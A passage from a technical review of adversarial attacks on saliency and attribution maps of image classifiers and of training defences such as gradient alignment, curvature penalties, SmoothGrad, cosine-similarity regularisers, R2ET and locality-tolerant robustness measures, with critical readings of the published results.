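The results also varied erratically with the number of path points used to update the weights, although adding points should only have made the calculation more exact. Chen and colleagues tested ten settings on digits, from 10 to 100 points. The intersection was highest at 50 points, with 71.4%, and lowest at 100, with 59.7%, which is below the 62.6% of adversarial training. The average over all ten settings was 67.7%. They chose 50 because it gave the best attribution robustness, and the main table repeats that run's figures exactly,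 so the digit result for IG-NORM is probably somewhat inflated.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh and colleagues avoid integrated gradients during training. They start from the observation that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks tend to look like the image itself, and they train for this resemblance directly. If the gradient $g$ is close to the image both before and after a perturbation, the two gradients must be close to each other:

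$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\|g(x)-x\|+\|\delta\| .$$

Taken literally, this bound is not very useful, because it compares gradients with brightness values. A gradient of zero everywhere would be perfectly stable, yet the right-hand side would be large. Singh and colleagues therefore use the cosine distance, $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$, which ignores length. By a similar argument, if the cosine between gradient and image is $c$ for both images, the angle between the two gradients is at most $2\arccos c$ plus the small angle between the images. This total stays below 90 degrees only if $c$ is above about 0.71.

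Their loss also involves the highest-scoring wrong class, $i^*$:

$$L=\log\!\Big(1+e^{\,d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{i^*},x)}\Big).$$

The added loss is low when the gradient for the correct class $y$ aligns with the image more closely than the gradient for the rival class does. An inner search of only three steps, starting from a random point within a perturbation budget of 8, looks for the input that makes this loss largest. Training then lowers both this loss and the ordinary loss at that input. As in the attack, softplus replaces ReLU wherever the calculation needs second derivatives.

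In tests of different losses on CIFAR-10, the cosine distance gave a top-100 intersection of 91%, and adding the rival class raised this to 93%. Penalising the change in the gradient directly gave 75%. The Euclidean distance, for which the bound was derived, did worst at 68%.

Sarkar and colleagues object that the method should fail when the object is darker than its surroundings or when other parts of the image are bright, because matching the map to brightness would pull importance away from the object.

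### Contrasting the correct class with its rival

Sarkar and colleagues instead want the map of the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and the map of its closest rival to be spread evenly. They turn each integrated-gradients map into a probability distribution over pixels, $P_{\text{true}}$ or $P_{\text{rival}}$, and compare it with the uniform distribution $U$:

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{rival}})-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}}).$$

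KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Minimising the loss flattens the rival's map and sharpens the correct class's map. Sarkar and colleagues also argue that their whole objective can substitute for adversarial training, but their argument assumes that $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is never negative, and successful training makes it negative.

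A second term penalises changes in attribution. The penalty is the size of the change when a perturbation pushes a pixel's score against its original sign. If the perturbation pushes the score further in the same direction, the change is multiplied by the original score, so changes to important pixels are penalised more heavily. The inner search is the one used in IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta=1$, because including the contrast term in the search would take too long.

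Compared with IG-SUM-NORM on the same small networks Chen and colleagues used, the intersection rose from 72.5% to 81.0% on digits, from 72.1% to 81.5% on clothing, from 74.0% to 77.2% on traffic signs and from 66.3% to 69.5% on flowers. Training took up to 25% longer. Sarkar and colleagues call all the intersection figures medians, but their IG-SUM-NORM figures are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues call averages, so the comparison may mix the two.

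The contribution of each new term is hard to see on the flower dataset. The contrast term alone gave 68.0%, the change penalty alone gave 68.4%, and both together gave 69.5%.

### Wider networks

Singh and colleagues used much wider residual networks than Chen and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues repeated two of their experiments. The table gives results for integrated gradients.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Top-k intersection | Tau |
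|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.3% | 40.3% | 0.49 |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 69.0% | 0.72 |
| | Alignment | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.92 |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 95.7% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| | Adversarial | 92.8% | 39.7% | 0.56 |
| | Alignment | 95.5% | 61.4% | 0.73 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.4% | 68.7% | 0.76 |
| | Adversarial | 98.4% | 86.1% | 0.88 |
| | Alignment | 98.5% | 92.0% | 0.89 |
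| | Contrast | 98.4% | 92.1% | 0.95 |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 93.9% | 38.2% | 0.56 |
| | Adversarial | 92.6% | 80.8% | 0.84 |
| | Alignment | 93.2% | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| | Contrast | 90.3% | 95.5% | 0.98 |

The choice of network made a large difference. With ordinary training and the same attack settings, the flower intersection was 38% for the wide network and 8% for the small one. Adversarial training on the wide network reached 81%, compared with 66% for IG-SUM-NORM on the small one. Singh and colleagues took the IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM figures in their table from the earlier paper, so part of their method's advantage over those two comes from the architecture.

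Compared with adversarial training on the same wide network, alignment clearly helped on CIFAR-10, but not on flowers. Adversarial training makes a network's labels harder to attack, but it does not always make its maps more stable. On house numbers, it lowered the intersection by 21 points, and alignment only restored the intersection to its level under ordinary training, although tau improved.

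### Penalising curvature

Wang and colleagues' method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalizes the loss's Hessian directly by adding its largest eigenvalue to the training loss. They use the formula $W(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W^\top$ from the previous section and get its eigenvalues from a smaller matrix with one row per class. For CIFAR-10, this matrix is 10 by 10, while the Hessian is 3,072 by 3,072. Training needs no inner search.

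The formula covers only the curvature that the softmax adds, so lowering this eigenvalue may not make the maps of the class scores more stable, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images for 50 iterations at each budget and summarized the results for budgets from 2 to 16 as the area under a curve. Dividing that area by the width of the range, 3 on their logarithmic scale, gives a rough average. For simple gradients multiplied by the input, average rho under the top-k attack was 0.62 with ordinary training, 0.67 with adversarial training, and 0.74 with the curvature penalty.

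But this was an unusually weak version of adversarial training. Its perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.25 on images scaled from 0 to 255, while an attack with a per-pixel budget of 8 can reach a length of 443. Wang and colleagues mention that adversarial training did much better when they rescaled the images to between 0 and 1. They also tested an ImageNet network adversarially trained with a per-pixel budget of 8. Its average rho was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary network.

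IG-NORM had the most stable maps in the CIFAR-10 comparison, with an average rho of 0.92. However, its training accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with about 81% for the curvature penalty, and each pass through the data took more than twice as long. Wang and colleagues also found it sensitive to the initial weights, and these results are from the best of several attempts.

### Averaging maps over noisy copies

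A user who cannot retrain a network can smooth its maps instead. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Wang and colleagues also tried Uniform Gradient, which draws the noise from a uniform distribution. They used 50 noisy copies for each map. They prove that, with unlimited copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Blurring evens out the narrow ridges and kinks that make the gradient change abruptly.

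The accompanying proof of stability is too weak to guarantee much at realistic budgets. If the network's output never exceeds $F$ in size and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance the image moves. On ImageNet, $\sigma$ was up to 51 brightness levels. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels who changes all 150,528 values by that amount moves the image a distance of 3,104. At $\sigma = 51$, the bound then allows a change of about $2.4F$, although no smoothed gradient can be longer than about $0.016F$. Wang and colleagues also mention Sparsified SmoothGrad, a 2019 variant with certified robustness.

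In practice, smoothing helped on ImageNet. The table gives rough averages over budgets from 2 to 16 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For the first two columns, Wang and colleagues aimed the top-k attack directly at each kind of map. For the next two, they aimed the mass-centre attack at the simple gradient, then computed the other maps for the same altered images.

| Map | Rho, direct attack | Centre shift, direct attack | Rho, attack on simple gradient | Centre shift, attack on simple gradient |
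|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.58 | 7.5 | 0.58 | 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 4.7 | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.72 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 |

The mass-centre attack, like the targeted attack, thus transfers from one kind of map to another. A perturbation made for the simple gradient changed integrated-gradients maps as much as one made for integrated gradients, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Smoothed maps changed less under both.

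The gain did not hold for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's average rho was 0.56, below the simple gradient's 0.62, although the centre of the SmoothGrad map moved less.

### How hard the tests were

In all these experiments, the attacker had full access to the defended network, and Wang and colleagues also differentiated through the smoothing. In that sense, the attacks took account of the defences. But they ran for only 50 or 100 iterations, compared with 300 in 2017, and none of the four papers reports whether more iterations would have done more damage.

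A defence can also appear to work through gradient masking, where the attacker's gradients become misleading but damaging perturbations still exist. Singh and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 100 and 500 steps and with a search that needs no gradients. Accuracy stayed at about 37% under the longer attacks and was 45% under the gradient-free one. All three attacks were aimed at the label, so they do not show that a longer or gradient-free attack on the map would also have failed.

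The table of smoothed maps gives some reason for doubt, because the direct attacks on SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient did hardly more damage than perturbations designed for a different map. An attack that exploited the smoothed map should have done better. This is weak evidence, since the two sets of results come from different versions of the attack and different numbers of images. The direct attacks may have been weak because 50 random copies give a noisy estimate of the direction in which to move.

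A more convincing test would add iterations until the damage levelled off, restart from several random points, and try perturbations made for other networks. It would also attack the order of all the pixels, because the top-k objective leaves out most of the ranking that tau measures.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps of these networks to the way adversarial training penalises gradients. For a small budget $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_1$, so adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, which favours a few large values and many near zero. Sparsity could protect the top pixels by widening the gap between them and the rest. But if k is larger than the number of pixels that matter, the remaining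 places in the top k go to pixels with nearly equal scores, which are easy to reorder.

Stability alone does not make a map trustworthy. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a network trained for stable maps may still rely on the wrong features. *Rethinking Robustness* raises a related problem with the tests, which largely ignore changes in the network's output, so a weakness of the network can be mistaken for a weakness of the attribution method.

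Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made maps steadier under Gaussian noise but worsened the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. For simple gradients on clothing images, this ratio rose from 11.0 to 13.1 (lower is better). Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training brought the ratio down to 11.8. Adversarial training sometimes reduced accuracy far more than in the 2019 experiments. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

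Training with a larger learning rate, which makes the weights move further at each step, may defend against the attack with less computation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove under idealised assumptions that a larger rate lowers the largest curvature with respect to the input. In their experiments, it made gradient maps more robust with almost no extra computation, while adversarial training and explicit curvature penalties took about four times as long.

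They also report that the robustness of maps depends heavily on optimisation choices, which earlier papers mostly did not discuss. This complicates the older comparisons, because Chen and colleagues did not use the same learning rates for all their networks. On traffic signs, the rate for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM was a tenth of the rate for ordinary training during most of the run. If a low rate makes maps less stable, this difference would have made their defences look worse, so it cannot explain the improvement.

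The benefit of a large learning rate often does not extend to maps built from attention weights, which many users of transformer networks rely on. Softmax makes these weights sum to one. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that training with a large learning rate lets the weights concentrate on fewer parts of the image, which can make the attention map easier to change. The benefit returned when they replaced softmax attention with a version that does not normalise the weights.

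## Attacking and protecting the whole ranking, from 2019

Most researchers who tested these defences reported Kendall's tau but ran the top-k attack, which does not target it. An attack aimed at tau might lower it further, so the published values may overstate how much of the ranking would survive such an attack.

### Why rank correlation is hard to optimise

Tau changes only when two pixels swap places in the ranking. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs, so a swap between neighbours in the ranking changes tau by less than two billionths. Tau and rho are both constant between swaps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere, like that of the top-k intersection.

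An obvious repair is to soften the comparison of each pair. If $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ before the perturbation and $b_i$ its score afterwards, then

$$\tau=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(a_i-a_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i-b_j).$$

An attacker can replace the second sign with $\tanh\big(s\,(b_i-b_j)\big)$, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and gets steeper as $s$ grows. With a large $s$, only pairs with nearly equal scores contribute to the gradient. With a small $s$, the curve is close to a straight line, and the sum becomes proportional to

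$$\sum_i (n+1-2R_i)\,b_i ,$$

where $R_i$ is the pixel's original rank. This version needs one term per pixel instead of a billion pairs. It resembles the top-k objective of 2017, except that the weights decrease steadily down the ranking instead of dropping at position k. It also has the same weakness, because it falls towards zero as the map flattens, even if the order stays the same.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, considered a sigmoid-smoothed comparison of this kind for a defence but decided against it because its gradient can vanish. Other researchers have used simpler substitutes, mainly Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

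### A confusion about the 2017 attack

In the original 2017 attack, Ghorbani and colleagues minimise the summed scores of the features that were originally in the top k, and use rank correlation (Spearman's) only to measure the result. Some later papers give the impression that the attack already optimised a rank correlation. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, write that they measure dissimilarity by Kendall's correlation on the top k pixels, as in the 2017 paper.

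The attack as described could not work anyway, because Kendall's correlation measures similarity and maximising it would make the two maps more alike. Sarkar and colleagues list the top-k attack in their settings for each image collection, so they almost certainly ran the usual attack and described it wrongly. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, make a smaller mistake by including the 2017 paper among those that evaluate with Kendall's correlation.

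### Rho or tau

Chen and colleagues replaced rho with tau in their 2019 work, Robust Attribution Regularization, because rho was often too high for maps that looked different. Sarkar and colleagues later published medians of both measures for the same wide networks, which lets readers check how much the choice matters.

| Training | Flowers, rho | Flowers, tau | Traffic signs, rho | Traffic signs, tau |
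|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.741 | 0.564 | 0.913 | 0.765 |
| Adversarial | 0.961 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.884 |
| Alignment | 0.963 | 0.849 | 0.980 | 0.893 |
| Contrast | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.950 |

Rho and tau put the four kinds of training in the same order on both collections. The formulas for normally distributed data predict the values of rho from tau to within 0.02, so the high values of rho in this comparison mostly reflect its different scale. Tau still has a practical advantage because it spreads out the scores of maps that are already similar. On traffic signs, the four values of tau span 0.19, compared with 0.08 for rho.

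### Pearson correlation

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, use Pearson's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, as a differentiable stand-in for the rank measures. If $r$ is the correlation between the integrated-gradients maps of the original and altered images, their penalty is $(1-r)/2$, which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Training minimises

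$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty<\epsilon}\frac{1-r\big(\mathrm{IG}(x'),\mathrm{IG}(x)\big)}{2}.$$

A second version puts the ordinary loss inside the maximum, so the search is also aimed at changing the label. Both maps start from a black baseline, so the penalty compares the maps a user would see. Robust Attribution Regularization instead penalised the attributions along the path between the two images.

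Computing the maximum requires an attack on Pearson correlation at every training step. As printed, the search for the first version starts at the original image, where the two maps coincide and the penalty's gradient is zero, so an implementation needs to start from a small random displacement, as the mass-centre attack does. The printed loop also stops when the label changes, but it returns the image with the changed label.

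Ivankay and colleagues compute the map with the original ReLU network and use softplus only for the second derivatives. They found that the sharpness $\beta$ of the softplus significantly affected how robust a network appeared, so robustness results from papers that use different values of $\beta$ may not be comparable.

For the final evaluation, they used the top-k attack again. Their networks did better than earlier defences on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and about as well on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a restricted version of ImageNet. They did not report how far tau would fall under the Pearson attack they had used in training.

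### When the substitutes mislead

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two maps, treated as lists of numbers. Pearson correlation is the same quantity after subtracting each map's average. The subtraction matters because saliency scores are never negative once their absolute values are taken. For example, two unrelated maps with exponentially distributed scores have a Pearson correlation of about 0 but a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

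Large scores dominate both measures. Take a map with scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1, and two maps that a perturbation might produce:

| Scores afterwards | Pearson | Cosine | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |

The first map reverses the order of the last three pixels, and the second keeps the whole order. Yet under both substitutes, the first map is closer to the original. An attacker who minimised either substitute would therefore prefer the second map, even though it leaves the ranking unchanged.

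### Wang and Kong's theorem

Wang and Kong give a theoretical reason to expect cosine similarity and tau to move together on average. Let $Y$ be the original map, with random positive scores, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two altered maps with no negative scores. The theorem assumes that a chain of small steps leads from $X$ to $X'$. Each step either exchanges two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1, and no step raises the cosine similarity with $Y$. Under these conditions,

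$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)],$$

where the average is over the maps $Y$ that satisfy the cosine conditions.

The argument for an exchange is short. Suppose that pixel $p$ scores higher than pixel $q$ in $X$. Exchanging their scores lowers the cosine only if

$$(x_p-x_q)(y_p-y_q)>0,$$

so $p$ must also score higher than $q$ in $Y$. The exchange turns this concordant pair into a discordant one. It can also affect pairs that involve a pixel ranked between them in $X$, but those changes either lower tau further or cancel. Tau therefore falls for every such $Y$, and this half of the proof doesn't need an average at all.

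The average is needed when a single score shrinks. Wang and Kong consider a top score that drops just below the next one, which reverses the order of one pair. They show that if the cosine fell, the probability that this pair was concordant before the drop is at least one half. Their calculation treats the two pixels' original scores as interchangeable, but a real map has a bright object and a dim background.

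The induction that extends the result to long chains is less secure. Each step uses only its own cosine condition, but the theorem averages over maps that satisfy all the conditions, and the other conditions can change the odds for a single pair.

The theorem also assumes that a chain exists. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found one at least 80% of the time, and they argue that the number of possible chains grows quickly with more features. They also compared one fixed list of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random ones, and cosine and tau rose together. The theorem gives the average direction of the effect but not its size, and it guarantees nothing about any particular image, so it is compatible with the four-pixel example above.

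Their case against Pearson correlation is weaker. They point out that for a nearly flat map, two tiny changes in opposite directions can move it from close to 1 to close to −1. But the ranking of such a map is unstable in the same way. If scores of 0.201, 0.200 and 0.199 become 0.199, 0.200 and 0.201, the ranking reverses completely, and Pearson correlation and tau are both −1, while cosine similarity is still 0.99997.

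### Training with cosine similarity

The defence that Wang and Kong build on the theorem, the integrated gradients regularizer, adds a cosine term to an adversarial training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x,y)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big).$$

They also formulate a search for the image $\tilde x$ that maximizes the cosine term, but they do not run it. To save time, they reuse the images that adversarial training already produced to attack the label, so they use cosine similarity as a training penalty, not as an attack objective. The loss as written uses signed integrated gradients, although the theorem is about non-negative scores.

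They combined the cosine term with standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES also penalises differences between the predictions for the original and altered images, and MART gives that penalty more weight where the network gives the correct class a low probability. The table gives top-k intersection and tau after 200 steps of the top-k attack, averaged over five attacks on each image.

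| Training | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 34.4%, 0.18 | 32.0%, 0.15 | 72.2%, 0.56 |
| Adversarial + cosine | 33.4%, 0.16 | 53.4%, 0.38 | 73.4%, 0.58 |
| TRADES | 36.4%, 0.21 | 57.0%, 0.26 | 78.3%, 0.69 |
| TRADES + Pearson | 52.0%, 0.43 | 79.2%, 0.58 | 71.3%, 0.52 |
| TRADES + cosine | 56.1%, 0.45 | 80.6%, 0.66 | 80.3%, 0.69 |
| MART | 32.5%, 0.13 | 58.6%, 0.43 | 76.1%, 0.62 |
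| MART + cosine | 37.3%, 0.19 | 58.0%, 0.43 | 76.6%, 0.63 |

Wang and Kong write that the cosine term improved on all the baselines in both measures, but in their results it raised the intersection in seven of nine comparisons and tau in eight. The gains with TRADES on digits and clothing are large. The gains on CIFAR-10 are all small, at most two percentage points. When added to TRADES, cosine also did better than Pearson on all three datasets, which is better evidence for the cosine term than the argument about flat maps.

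Some of the gain had a price. On clothing, adding the cosine term to standard adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.8% to 81.0%.

Chance inflates the CIFAR-10 intersections because k was 1,000. Each image has only 1,024 pixels, and any two sets of 1,000 pixels must share at least 97.6% of their members. The reported intersections are much lower, so the ranking must have covered the 3,072 colour values separately. Two random sets of 1,000 colour values would share 33% on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full overlap, the best network's 80.3% becomes 0.71, and an ordinarily trained network's 46.7% becomes 0.21.

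The cosine term may work by keeping the same units switched on. A ReLU network's gradient changes when units cross their kinks, and for a network with one hidden layer and random weights, Wang and Kong show that the cosine between two maps is approximately

$$\frac{P(A\cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the events that a unit is on for the original and the altered image. This ratio, which is 1 when the same units are on for both images, rose with the cosine term in all their trained networks. It rose most for TRADES, where the maps also became much more stable. With standard adversarial training on digits it went only from 0.40 to 0.43, and the maps became slightly less stable.

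### Why the scale of the map should not count

Many defences penalise the distance between two gradients. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, object that a network can reduce this distance without changing its normalised maps. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.01 makes the distance 100 times smaller but leaves the label and the ranking unchanged. The same rescaling also reduces a penalty on the size of the Hessian.

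They therefore propose a criterion that ignores scale, $\tfrac12(1-\cos)$, applied to the gradients at two nearby images. For a smooth network and a small perturbation of length $\epsilon$, it is at most about

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F}{\|\nabla S(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

The Hessian now appears relative to the gradient, much as in the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues. Ranks are invariant to even more changes than cosine similarity is, since any change that preserves the order of the features leaves their ranks the same.

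Joo and colleagues include both a distance penalty and a cosine penalty in their loss. They argue that with a cosine penalty alone, the gradient could keep its direction near a training image while its length fell almost to zero, and then flip just outside the region that training had covered. They average both penalties over uniform random noise instead of searching for the worst case. This takes little enough computation to make training practical on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

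| Training of a ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.724 | 79.0% | 0.790 |
| Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 78.9% | 0.830 |
| Distance penalty | 93.3% | 0.908 | 78.0% | 0.913 |
| Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 78.0% | 0.942 |

Similarity here is the cosine between simple-gradient maps before and after adding uniform noise of up to 16 brightness levels to the image. This is close to the quantity the loss optimises, so the test favours the method. Joo and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, then revealed the image's pixels in the order given by the attacked map. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the correct class as the pixels were revealed was 32% for the ordinary network and 49% for theirs. They did not test an untargeted attack or report a rank correlation, so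 the benefit for rankings is plausible but unmeasured.

### Widening the gaps between scores

Even a criterion that ignores scale can miss a change of order when two scores are close. Chen, Guo and colleagues make this point about distances between maps, and an example with three features is enough to show it.

| Scores | Distance from original | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0 | |
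| 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 | 0.06 | The first two features swap |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.24 | Unchanged |

The second map is four times as close to the original as the third, yet only the second has a new top feature. If the original scores had been 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same change of 0.04 would not have changed the order. Chen, Guo and colleagues propose a defence called R2ET, which trains a network to have wider gaps between feature scores.

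Let $h_{ij}$ be the gap between the scores of features $i$ and $j$, and let $H_i$ be row $i$ of the Hessian, which gives the rate at which score $i$ changes. The two features cannot swap as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{h_{ij}}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|_2}.$$

A ranking is therefore stable when the gaps are wide and the scores change slowly relative to each other. The bound does not depend on the scale of the network's output. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that training on this ratio directly was less stable and converged less easily, so R2ET uses separate terms:

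$$\ell(x)-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\ \sum_{j>k}h_{ij}+\lambda_2\|H\|_2 .$$

The features are numbered by rank, and the sums pair each of the top k with every feature outside the top k. With 50,176 pixels and k = 1,000, this covers 49 million pairs, about 4% of the total. R2ET protects the boundary of the top k but not the order on either side. The double sum takes little compute because it equals $n-k$ times the sum of the top scores minus $k$ times the sum of the rest. Training needs two extra backward passes per step, whereas adversarial training of maps may search for 40 iterations. Since no true ranking is available, each step preserves the ranking from the step before.

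But the total gap can grow if a single top feature rises while features k and k + 1 remain almost tied. A variant therefore uses only the k pairs with the smallest gaps.

### How well R2ET worked

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested their networks with an attack that minimises the same double sum. If the scores are normalised to add up to one, the sum equals $n$ times the share of the original top k, minus $k$, so minimising it is exactly the top-k attack of 2017. But they define the sum on raw gradients, so their attacker can also lower it by shrinking the whole map.

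For comparison, they ran an attack that maximises the squared distance between the maps. On ordinarily trained networks, the ranking attack did more damage on seven of eight datasets and almost the same on the other. On ADHD, a collection of brain graphs, it left 46% of the top features in place, compared with 81% for the distance attack. The difference was small on images, where the ranking attack left 59% in place for digits and 67% for CIFAR-10, and the distance attack left 64% and 68%.

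The distance attack was sometimes stronger than the ranking attack. On medical eye scans, where the explanation ranked 512 internal neurons instead of pixels, it did more damage to all eight defended networks. A defence tested there only against the ranking attack would have seemed more robust than it was.

The next table gives top-k intersections, as percentages, under the ranking attack on simple-gradient maps. It shows the effects of the gap terms and the curvature penalty separately.

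| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 83.0 |
| Curvature penalty only | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 78.4 |
| All gaps only | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| All gaps and curvature | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 80.4 |
| Smallest gaps only | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 95.8 |
| Smallest gaps and curvature | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 75.1 |

On the two image collections, the best version of R2ET beat the curvature penalty alone by less than one percentage point, so most of the protection did not require the gap terms. On CIFAR-10, widening all gaps hardly helped, but widening the smallest ones raised the intersection by 11 points, as expected if near-ties at the boundary were the problem. The results on the brain graphs are the strongest evidence for combining the terms.

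Inputs with larger gaps were harder to attack. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with 16 features, Chen, Guo and colleagues counted the iterations an attacker needed to swap the first pair across the top-k boundary. This count had a correlation of 0.89 with the average gap around the input, but only 0.06 with the size of the Hessian. They recommend omitting the curvature penalty for data with few features, where it often did harm. On the bank data, with 18 features, adding the penalty to the gap terms lowered the intersection from 100% to 80%, below the level of ordinary training.

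## Whether the measures exaggerate the damage, from 2023

Most of the results for attacks and defences so far are top-k intersections, which count a pixel as lost even if its importance has only moved to the pixel beside it. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes maps look more fragile than they are and makes random noise look like a strong attack. They repeated the 2017 attacks and the noise baseline with measures that tolerate small movements. Most of the damage from noise disappeared, but on ImageNet most of the damage from the attacks remained, so the difference between the attacks and noise grew.

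### Near-ties at the edge of the top k

The table uses an example row of eight pixels, in which the middle four hold most of the importance in nearly equal shares. It gives the original scores and two maps that a perturbation might produce.

| Scores | Top-2 intersection | Rho | Centre shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.03, 0.06, 0.20, 0.19, 0.21, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Reshuffled: 0.03, 0.06, 0.19, 0.20, 0.18, 0.21, 0.08, 0.05 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
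| Moved: 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | 0% | 0.10 | 1.15 |

In the reshuffled map, no score has changed by more than 0.03 and the bright region has not moved. But the two highest-scoring pixels are now pixels 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5, so the intersection is zero. The intersection is also zero for the moved map, where the whole bright region has shifted two pixels to the right.

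Real maps have many more pixels near the cut-off. If the scores of 50,176 pixels follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and few large ones, 324 of the top 1,000 pixels score less than 10% above the cut-off, and another 479 pixels score less than 10% below it. Noise that changed individual scores by about 10% could replace up to a third of the top 1,000 without creating a new bright region.

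Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study near-ties in tabular data, where the explanation method itself is random and gives slightly different scores on each run. They measure how far apart two features' scores are by the overlap of their distributions. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between their means, the separation is

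$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as the overlap vanishes. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.08, and a gap of four standard deviations gives 0.98. When Conti and colleagues put more and more features into the same range of importance, the reliable part at the top of the ranking got shorter. They studied randomness in the method, not changes to the input, but an image with tens of thousands of pixels is crowded in the same way.

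### Measures with a tolerance

Kamath and colleagues call their measures LENS, for "locality-sensitive". Let $S$ be the set of the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the set afterwards. Let $N_w(S)$ be every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$, so that a tolerance of one pixel gives a 3 by 3 window and a tolerance of three gives a 7 by 7 window. The two measures are

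$$\text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. Recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. These names reverse the usual ones, since precision normally describes the new set. With a tolerance of zero, both equal the ordinary intersection. In the eight-pixel row, a tolerance of one separates the two maps as intended, raising both measures from 0 to 100% for the reshuffled map and leaving both at 0 for the moved one.

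Precision alone can be misleading, because one new pixel can match many original ones. Suppose the original top 1,000 pixels form a block about 32 pixels wide. With a tolerance of three pixels, 25 new pixels spaced evenly inside the block would be enough for a precision of 100%. If the other 975 new pixels were at the opposite end of the image, precision would still be 100%, but recall would be only 2.5%.

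For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues first replace each score with the average over its window,

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{1}{(2w+1)^2}\sum_{(p,q)\in N_w(i,j)}a_{pq},$$

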